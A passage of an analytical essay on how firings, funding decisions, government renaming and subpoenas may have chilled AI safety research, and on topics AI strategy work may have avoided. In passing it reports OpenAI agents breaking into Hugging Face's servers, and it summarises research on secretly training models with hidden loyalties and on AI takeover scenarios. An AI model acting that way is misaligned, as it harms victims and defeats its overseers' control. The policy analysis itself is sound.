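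### Three dismissals in October 2026

The best-documented penalties are dismissals, but OpenAI and the people it dismissed disagree about what the penalty was for.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. On September 12 Altman promised to give independent evaluators much wider access. About three weeks later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on it; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

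Each of the three described the reason differently, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher tells it | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
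| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her old access to the inbox, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what the information was.

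Later reports may explain some of OpenAI's suspicion. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, were set to disappear. Many people use that setting routinely, but it means that neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use those messages to show whether anyone leaked.

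Korbak, Wang and Balesni may have broken a rule and still have been doing their jobs. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they say that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at the time. An investigator in that position could easily share something that a manager later decides was confidential.

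The letter's main complaint is about the effect on employees who stayed. If conduct that was normal in September was a firing offence in October, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". That argument applies whether or not the dismissals were justified. An employee who knows that a colleague was fired for selling a secret knows what to avoid, but one who hears only that three people mishandled information may avoid outside evaluators altogether, and perhaps private messages and internal criticism too. Something similar happened with gun research after the Dickey Amendment.

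OpenAI responded with a conciliatory internal memo. In it, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors and preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models. The research leader also wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

There is some evidence that dissent at OpenAI was common before October. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition that summer about slowing the most advanced AI. Knowing how many would sign a similar petition now would be informative, although opinions about AI may also have changed since. The letter itself is weak evidence that employees are afraid, because its writers had left the company, felt wronged, and were reporting what they believed about former colleagues. But frightened employees are unlikely to come forward to confirm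 it.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah imply that the researchers lost their jobs for talking to evaluators. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed a White House accord promising to work with an independent evaluator. The three are outside critics who help AI whistleblowers or have worked at an AI company, and they argue that under voluntary rules a company shares what it likes and hides the rest. They note that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. That supports their argument about voluntary rules, but not their implication about why the researchers were dismissed.

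On October 29 twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence. Their letter also says, citing the *New York Times*, that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the problem in that case was that the executives had other priorities, not that employees stayed silent. The same was true of the warnings about Iran that reached the White House in September 1978.

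In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by complaining to the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his complaints had led to his dismissal. Two months after the dismissal was reported, he published a book-length essay on AI strategy that officials and investors read widely.

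### One donor and many grantees

Researchers outside the companies depend on grants, and for years much of the money for work on AI risk came from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended most of the grants.

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one area. It said that it wasn't judging the value of the work, but that each new cause took its leaders' time and energy and it wanted to concentrate on causes they felt more committed to. It didn't publish a list, but people who worked in the affected areas said they included wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, gene editing, and research on whether AI systems could have morally important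 experiences.

In public comments, Moskovitz said that besides paying for every cause he funded, he had to defend it and worry about it. He also mentioned anxiety about retaliation for his political work that year. He explained that the attacks he wanted less exposure to included those from effective altruists who wanted to argue about where he drew the lines. He wasn't convinced about insect welfare and preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

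Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong and had lost some of its funding, thinks reputation was the main reason. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claims that Moskovitz became more worried about his image around 2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. By his account, a project therefore had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, not just safe in fact. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided".

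The disagreement matters because a donor who declines to fund work he doubts isn't censoring anyone. A better argument might have changed Moskovitz's mind if he just found insect research unconvincing, but not if he feared embarrassment. His comments suggest that he had both reasons and that their weight varied by cause.

Habryka's claim about obviousness, if correct, would explain how a small withdrawal could frighten a lot of people. For example, Open Philanthropy's staff might have 20 good proposals, four of which the donor would object to. The staff can tell that eight are safe but aren't sure about the other twelve. If they recommend only the eight, the donor's objections to four projects will have stopped twelve. Applicants who hear about this will drop some ideas before writing them down, so nobody can count those.

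Grantees did report something like a chilling effect. When Habryka told Moskovitz that people were now more afraid to speak or act, Moskovitz accepted his account, said he had not intended this effect, and offered to try to reduce it. Funders rarely concede this, but Moskovitz was relying on one critic's impression.

Good Ventures has since reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 it became open again to funding work on the moral status of AI systems and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. The second change suggests that its earlier limits were partly political. For the first nine months of a Republican administration, the field's largest donor had been less willing to fund some of the work most likely to interest Republican officials.

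The amounts were small, but 5% of a large foundation's budget can be nearly all the money in a young field. Open Philanthropy had itself called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes early success working with other donors, which should reduce that risk. Habryka complained that Open Philanthropy had earlier discouraged him from building alternatives, and Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time.

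### Dropping the word "safety"

The US government also put pressure on the vocabulary AI researchers use, as it did with the flagged words of 2025. In March 2025 WIRED reported that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had sent a new agreement to members of its research consortium, which included more than 200 companies, universities and other groups. The institute had previously asked members for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", but the new agreement omitted all three terms. The institute now asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and it dropped earlier language about finding and fixing discrimination by AI models.

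The administration was open about its reasons. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain had renamed its own institute in February, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

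The new agreement governed what members did with the institute and didn't stop them from publishing anything else. Researchers who valued the partnership could still have worried about losing it, but there is no public record of the institute expelling a member for writing about fairness.

The change probably affected research on AI safety and research on discrimination differently. Much AI safety work also fits under "security", and in September 2025 the renamed American centre published tests of how easily attackers could hijack Chinese models. A researcher who studies whether a hiring program discriminates against women has no such alternative label. Rohner and colleagues found a similar difference in economics between research on the environment and research on gender and race.

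### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

A company can also put pressure on people it doesn't employ. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk to stop it from becoming a more conventional business, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small group that campaigns on AI policy, said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home during dinner. OpenAI sought his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a state bill on AI safety.

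Kwon replied that Encode had joined the legal dispute by filing a brief on Musk's side of the question, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether Musk was involved. Subpoenas are an ordinary part of a lawsuit, and this is a fair reason to ask Encode about Musk but a much weaker reason to ask about a state bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which OpenAI also subpoenaed, said his group had no connection to Musk and that the subpoena asked it to identify every journalist and former employee it had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

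These groups had to hire lawyers or find some who would work for free, and Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his group. Former employees who had talked to the groups in confidence also had reason to worry, since OpenAI was asking for their names. But both men responded by criticising OpenAI more loudly, and the governor of California signed SB 53. People whom pressure emboldens, like the NIH grantees who became more determined after the 2003 controversy, are the easiest to hear about, since a group that quietly stopped criticising OpenAI would not have posted about it.

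Joshua Achiam, who then led a team at OpenAI concerned with its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career. He kept his job, and OpenAI later made him its chief futurist.

### What whistleblower laws cover

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some AI researchers legal protection. It covers employees of advanced-model developers who assess or manage the models' most serious risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or use contracts to stop them from reporting. A catastrophic danger is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people within the company who have the power to act. Large developers must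 also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The law would have blocked some uses of OpenAI's old exit agreement, but it wouldn't help most of the people in these disputes. An economist who finds that AI is destroying jobs has not found what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. METR is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI, so the law doesn't clearly protect an employee who tells METR too much. That gap may be why the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information.

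A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would cover more workers and a wider range of dangers, and employees could not sign away its protections. The European Commission opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. Both are for reporting dangers or violations, and neither would oblige a company to let its researchers publish a discouraging result. A law that did so would be hard to enforce, since managers can always say that a paper wasn't good enough.

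### Has published work changed?

No one has studied AI researchers the way Rohner and colleagues studied economists. The evidence that AI researchers published less, or published different work, is testimony from people who were there.

A comparison would be difficult even with the company's cooperation. Suppose OpenAI's economists used to publish six papers a year, half of them with findings the company disliked, and then only one of their next six had such findings. Even if nothing had changed, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing one or no such papers. A fall that large would leave a reader suspicious but not convinced. Comparing several years of papers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would help, though the companies may all have grown more secretive at once for commercial reasons. It is also too early to judge the effect of the October 2026 dismissals, because the papers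 that appeared in the following weeks were mostly finished before them.

The effect on funding is easier to study. Good Ventures' grants are mostly public, so someone could add up what it spent on digital minds before 2024, during the gap and after October 2025, then check whether other donors made up the difference. That would show how much money the subject lost. They could also ask the researchers who left the subject what they had planned to do.

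Former employees have published a good deal. Aschenbrenner's essay and Kokotajlo's later forecasts reached far more readers than most papers from inside AI labs. But after leaving, they could no longer see their former employer's newest models or internal results, and the colleagues who still had access also had the most reason to be careful about what they said publicly.

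## What AI strategy work may have misjudged

*AI strategy work* is research and advice on how AI will develop and what governments, companies and others should do about it. Critics within the field say their colleagues have avoided four subjects: slowing AI down, the risk of human extinction, party politics, and China. This could have led strategists to give bad advice. But they may also have made mistakes because they knew too little, or given advice that was sensible until the world changed.

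### Slowing AI down

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) writes that some people who feared AI might kill everyone spent about fifteen years trying to design a superhuman AI that would be perfectly good. By her account, when others suggested trying to stop dangerous AI instead, the usual answer was that this would require coordinating too many people. Grace, who runs surveys of AI researchers, says people had discussed how to avoid speeding AI up and how companies might coordinate later, but hardly anyone had seriously considered trying to slow it down right away.

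Many of the reasons Grace heard were ordinary arguments, such as that regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Others were social. Safety researchers had friends at AI companies and didn't want to seem to betray them, people who loved technology hated to sound like Luddites, and the phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism. Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo". This evidence comes from two people, and Grace warns that she had only a "one-person window" into a large community.

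Grace used a simple game to examine the argument she heard most about, that anyone who slowed down would lose a race. Two players each have ten units of wealth, and building advanced AI costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, but if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the rival builds, a player loses 6 units on average by building too and 10 by holding back. If the rival holds back, a player loses 1 unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does, and two players who trust each other can both safely stop.

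With these payoffs, if the chance of catastrophe is below 45%, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 8%. Grace says she made up the payoffs. The game shows that strategists couldn't dismiss slowing down without first arguing about the size of the risk and how bad losing would be, but it can't show that slowing down is wise.

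### What the public wanted

Strategists also made assumptions about voters. Grace quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because "everyone (politicians, voters, lobbyists, business, etc.) likes scientific research and technological development". Early polling partly supported his view. In a 2018 survey by GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford, slightly more Americans supported than opposed developing AI that could outperform the median person at almost all economically relevant tasks.

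Other polls suggested that Americans wanted more caution. In November 2022, a month before Grace's essay, a Harris-MITRE poll found that 82% would support government regulation of AI. The following March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Rethink Priorities, a research group with ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults a few weeks later, and about twice as many supported a pause as opposed one. YouGov's polls had found even more support, perhaps because Rethink Priorities also told respondents that some technology leaders disagreed with the letter.

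By 2026, large majorities thought AI was moving too fast, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll that Labow (2026) describes in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

| Poll | Date | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2018 | 27% opposed developing high-level machine intelligence | 31% supported it |
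| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 51% supported a pause on some AI research | 25% opposed it |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% said AI was advancing too quickly | 2% said too slowly |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% said AI was developing too fast | 8% said too slowly |

The questions differ too much to measure how far opinion moved, since a person can want advanced AI and also want companies to build it more slowly. But the 2023 polls suggest that Byrnes had misjudged voters, unless they changed their minds in the four months after Grace's essay. That is possible, because ChatGPT had come out only three weeks before the essay. A poll in 2021 or 2022 would have settled the question. The movement had hundreds of millions of dollars and could easily have paid for one, so probably nobody thought a slowdown was worth asking about.

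Byrnes may still have been right about the politics. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and politicians can safely ignore an opinion that voters rarely think about. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a pause.

### A different reason for not slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023. He thinks the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. In 2026 he changed his mind about a slowdown, after AI began to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

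If Amodei is right that extra time would have been nearly useless, strategists lost little by ignoring the idea of a slowdown. His argument is a decent reason for not slowing down in 2023, but a weaker one for not studying how to slow down, since governments may need years to negotiate an agreement and learn to verify it. He also had a commercial interest in not pausing, though he had the same interest when he called for a slowdown in 2026.

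In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new regulator had written rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might cover models that people already use. If strategists had spent more time on the subject, legislators might have had a better definition to borrow, but nobody can show that they would have used it.

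Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law limiting the speed of AI development. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about pausing and wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to reach a deal with China. All of these people now argue about a slowdown in public, under their own names, so whatever taboo there was has gone.

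Avoidance probably explains part of the earlier neglect. Grace described the avoidance at the time, and the assumption about voters would have been easy to check. But Grace also lists many sincere arguments against slowing down AI, and someone who found them convincing would have dropped the subject without being afraid of it.

### How plainly to talk about extinction

People who privately want AI development to stop may ask for something milder in public. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour attacked this habit in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They say that too many of the investors, politicians and safety researchers they had talked to told them that stopping would be best but was infeasible. These people said they backed a feasible policy instead and kept quiet about wanting a stop so that they would be taken seriously.

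Leahy and Alfour call this lying, because it predictably leads others to false beliefs. Their main example is the "responsible scaling policy", in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Many safety researchers publicly praised such policies. When Leahy and Alfour then called for a stop, officials and others told them that most of the safety community disagreed.

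In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to the word "lying". Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as she doesn't hide her preference for $20. This is a good example, but it also shows what Leahy and Alfour were complaining about. If every economist who wants $20 mentions only $15, a legislator will think $15 is the most any expert wants. Joe Collman made this point in a comment that *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies* reproduces. He wanted everyone with influence over policy to know that many experts thought a stop would be ideal and doubted only whether it was achievable.

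One commenter suggested that organisations state both what they ideally want and what they are asking for now. Some people already did this, including Paul Christiano, whose work lay behind the scaling policies. Leahy and Alfour had accused him of the "loudest silence", but that same month he wrote that a global, well-enforced pause would reduce the risk further than even very good scaling policies, though it would be hard to achieve and have major downsides.

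Nobody can check how common the hidden belief was, because Leahy and Alfour don't say whom they talked to. Moderate language may also be accurate. The median machine learning researcher in Grace's surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5% to 10%. They could answer without having their names attached to their estimates, so many of them probably do hold moderate views. A researcher who thinks the risk is 5% would be exaggerating if she told a senator that everyone will die, but she would be leaving out something important if she mentioned only bias and fraud.

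### Do officials listen to blunt warnings?

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates underestimate their audience. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

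The story rests on Soares's word, and he can't name the official. His attempts to get endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, are better evidence. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Soares is unusually open about the people who didn't help. Most AI professionals and elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. If he is right about them, those members were hiding their views, and colleagues who shared their fears had no way of knowing that they agreed.

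García Martínez gives more systematic evidence in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She works for ControlAI, a campaign group, and briefed more than 70 British legislators from several parties between late 2024 and May 2025. People had told the group that no legislator would sign a statement that AI might cause human extinction, but about one in three of those she met signed. *ControlAI’s 2025 Impact Report* later reported more than 110 supporters.

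Legislators who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI are probably more worried than those who don't, so one in three is too high an estimate for Parliament as a whole. ControlAI also has a reason to publicise its successes, and Leahy now runs its American work. But even a biased sample can refute the prediction that nobody would sign.

García Martínez showed legislators a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and let them read the names of the Nobel laureates and company heads who had signed it. She didn't open by saying that AI might kill everyone, because legislators would then ask her to prove it. Her approach resembles the experiment in which Democrats were more willing to oppose defunding the police when they could cite a newspaper article. The same pitch might have failed in 2021, before the statement existed. Similarly, a friend of Soares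 who helped draft a California AI bill said that the success of blunt language in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

A single case like that bill, SB 1047, can settle little. Soares had wanted its drafters to say much more about extinction. They preferred a milder bill, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary industry regulation, because nobody who feared extinction would ask only for annual reports. A year later the governor signed SB 53, which was milder still. Its passage supports the friend's view if the aim was to pass a law, but Soares would say that the law does far too little.

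The only randomised evidence is discouraging for Soares's view. In GovAI's 2018 survey, a message about AI's threat to humanity did not change Americans' policy preferences. But the respondents were members of the public reading a short text, years before most of them had used a chatbot. A campaign group could run a better test by giving a blunt briefing to a random half of the legislators it meets and a measured one to the rest, then comparing how many in each group support the same proposal.

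Some advocates probably misjudged officials. By April 2026, members of both parties were airing their fears about AI at a congressional round table, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Min's website. But by then officials had seen three more years of AI progress, and no one recorded what they thought in 2022.

### A president with no name

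In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, Lifland and two others. It is a month-by-month story in which AI automates its own development and then either takes over or comes under the control of a small group. The leading company is called "OpenBrain" because the writers didn't want to single out a real one. The main American politicians are "the President" and "the Vice President", and there is little about their parties.

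At the turning point, a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. It votes six to four to carry on in one ending, and six to four to slow down in the other. One changed vote would produce a tie, so it matters a good deal who chose the members. Because the president is unnamed, the scenario can't include favours the president owes to a particular chief executive or promises the president made to voters about AI.

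This omission probably misled few people, because everyone who read the story in 2025 knew who the president was and could fill in the rest. Using names might also have made the story worse. Donald Trump and Elon Musk fell out publicly two months after it appeared, so a plot that relied on their friendship would have quickly become outdated. Neutrality may have helped the story reach people in power, since Vice President JD Vance read it, but nobody knows whether he would have stopped reading a version that named him.

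A forecast of American policy needs to account for politics more than a story does. President Joe Biden signed a large executive order on AI in October 2023. Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel it, the Republican platform included the same promise in July 2024, and Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Anyone who made long-term plans around the order in the spring of 2024 without discussing the election made the same mistake as the vaccine forecasters in the earlier example. Some strategists surely did discuss the election, and nobody has counted how many plans left it out.

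### What neutrality gained and lost

Groups that avoid taking sides can work with both parties. ControlAI calls itself "strictly non-partisan" and says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. After the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a report on Representative Lieu's website. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the incident.

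We can't credit neutral advocates for all this, because Republican governors and child safety campaigners had their own reasons to defend state laws, and legislators would have reacted to the attack anyway. To estimate the effect of neutrality, we would need to compare this with a similar issue on which advocates took sides from the start.

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. But there are signs of a growing partisan split. Rethink Priorities found no clear party difference in support for a pause in 2023. Around the start of June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points instead of five. The two pollsters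 use different samples, and another poll could show a smaller gap. But in the meantime Sanders and Casar had proposed their ban, and Trump had opposed a slowdown for fear of helping China, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

If the split is real, strategists need to discuss it. An adviser who writes that "Americans support slowing AI down" will mislead a Republican senator whose own voters are almost evenly divided. The adviser can report the difference without supporting either party, much as a doctor can report that men and women respond differently to a drug. Readers may still see this as taking sides. Neutral groups may also have missed some allies, because until October 2025 the field's largest donor was less willing to fund right-of-centre work on AI policy.

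### AI and coups

AI strategists have addressed the possibility of Americans seizing power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025 through Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They say outright that a head of state, a military officer or the head of an AI company could use AI to take over, even in an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that nobody can seize a country alone, because a would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse or warn others. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. They describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person, and the hidden loyalty could survive as armies and agencies adopted the model. Or a small group could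 keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack. They recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to the most powerful systems.

They describe the danger mainly by office rather than by asking which living politicians might attempt a coup, and this can hide large differences in risk between leaders. Suppose that one of 40 national leaders has a 20% chance of attempting a coup if AI makes it feasible, and the other 39 have a 0.5% chance each. The average is about 1%. An analyst who knows only that these people are heads of state will give each of them 1%, which is half a percentage point too high for 39 of them and 19 points too low for the other.

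But audits and shared access protect against all 40 without anyone accusing a particular leader. If the analysts named one, his supporters would have a reason to oppose the safeguards, and the analysts might lose access to his government. This seems to be a good reason to leave names out of a report on safeguards, but not out of a forecast, which somebody should make, in private if necessary.

Earlier strategists wrote much more about AI systems that escape control than about people who use obedient ones. They may have been reluctant to suggest that their own president or a nearby company might attempt a coup. They may also have thought that obedient AI soldiers and civil servants were decades away. No insider has given an account of suppressed work on coups comparable to Grace's account of slowing down AI, so it is only a guess that strategists avoided the topic.

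### China

Strategists may avoid studying a treaty with China for fear of seeming naive, or ways to weaken China's AI companies for fear of seeming hostile. Either fear could push them towards the safe middle position that the United States should stay ahead and be careful.

In 2022, Grace noticed a related habit. When people asked what "we" should do, they meant the United States or the AI safety community, and they assumed that nobody could influence anyone in Asia. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers there, and perhaps a hundred had replied. Talking to them had been much like talking to Americans. She also pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the United States to accept. This is one person's impression of what her friends neglected, and her exchanges were with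 researchers, who are easier to talk to than governments.

By 2025 strategists were openly discussing both sabotage and international agreements. In March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that countries should deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. In November, researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence. The US and Chinese governments had also held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

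Lifland and Amodei don't seem to be avoiding each other's proposals, but they still disagree about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks an agreement is probably necessary. Amodei says even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But by his own estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so even this shorter slowdown needs either China's cooperation or a longer lead. He therefore asks for talks on safety and for continued limits on selling advanced chips to China.

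Elected officials may face more pressure. Soon after Vance read *AI 2027*, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, and wondered whether China would pause too. Soares took this as a good sign because he thought Vance was considering the real problem, while some of Soares's friends thought it showed that Vance was set on racing. A politician would give much the same answer whether he feared China or feared looking weak on it.

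Lack of knowledge explains any narrowness in AI strategy work before 2025 at least as well as fear does. Few AI strategists read Chinese, and some of the China scholars who could have helped them had their own reasons to avoid sensitive projects. A researcher could learn more by asking people in both groups which papers they considered writing but didn't, and why.

### Large errors without a taboo

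AI strategists have also changed their minds dramatically about when AI will match or exceed human experts, a subject they discuss constantly. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, pushed its forecast dates back by several years. In November 2026 it moved them much earlier. All the forecasters behind the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it down. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their main new evidence was an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company.

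Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but they disagree so much that some must have been badly wrong. A taboo seems an unlikely cause, because the group publishes its dates and methods and invites criticism. Fear also usually pushes stated opinions in one direction, whereas these forecasts moved later and then earlier, as one would expect if people were reacting to surprising evidence.

Surveys of AI researchers show an equally large change. In Grace's 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In the survey a year later, the date was 2047. The survey didn't attach names to answers, so embarrassment about giving early dates shouldn't have made much difference, even though people who predicted superhuman AI soon had long risked looking like cranks.

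Ordinary Americans had expected AI much sooner than experts did. The median respondent in GovAI's 2018 survey gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by 2028. The public's forecast may turn out to be closer than the experts', but that wouldn't show that the experts were hiding something, since people who have never thought about a question often give an answer near 50%.

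If forecasters can be wrong by a decade or more on a question they discuss every week, they can easily be wrong about voters without any taboo. A mistake about slowdowns, coups or China therefore doesn't by itself show that avoidance was the cause. Avoidance is a good explanation only if forecasts are worse on sensitive subjects than on equally difficult safe ones, or if people answer differently when they are anonymous.

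### A test with and without names

Researchers could check both by extending the earlier experiment on named and anonymous health economists so that the same experts answer the same questions twice. Suppose 100 AI strategists each give probabilities for 40 events, half of them sensitive and half safe. A sensitive question might be whether the United States and China will sign an agreement limiting AI training by a certain date, whether a named official will leave office, or whether Congress will vote on a pause. A safe one might be whether a model will exceed a certain score on a mathematics test. The strategists answer once anonymously and again a month later, knowing that the organisers will publish their forecasts under their names. A random half do this in the opposite order, so that news during the month affects both sets of answers equally.

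Matching a person's anonymous answers to her named ones would reveal who gave them, so the organisers can compare only the averages. If forecasts vary as much as in the economists' example, a gap of ten points would still be hard to attribute to chance.

The safe questions control for the possibility that people also think harder when their names are attached, as newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee seem to have done after 1993. If named forecasts differ from anonymous ones by ten points on sensitive questions and by two on safe ones, the effect of the subject itself is about eight points.

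As with the economists, it would take much longer to learn whether anonymity made the forecasts more accurate. Suppose that each sensitive event has a 30% chance of happening, and that the anonymous forecasts average 30% and the named ones 20%. The organisers would then need about 336 independent questions before the expected difference in Brier scores was twice its standard error. At 20 new sensitive questions every three months, this would take just over four years. If the averages were 20 points apart instead of 10, the organisers would need only 84 questions, which would take about a year.

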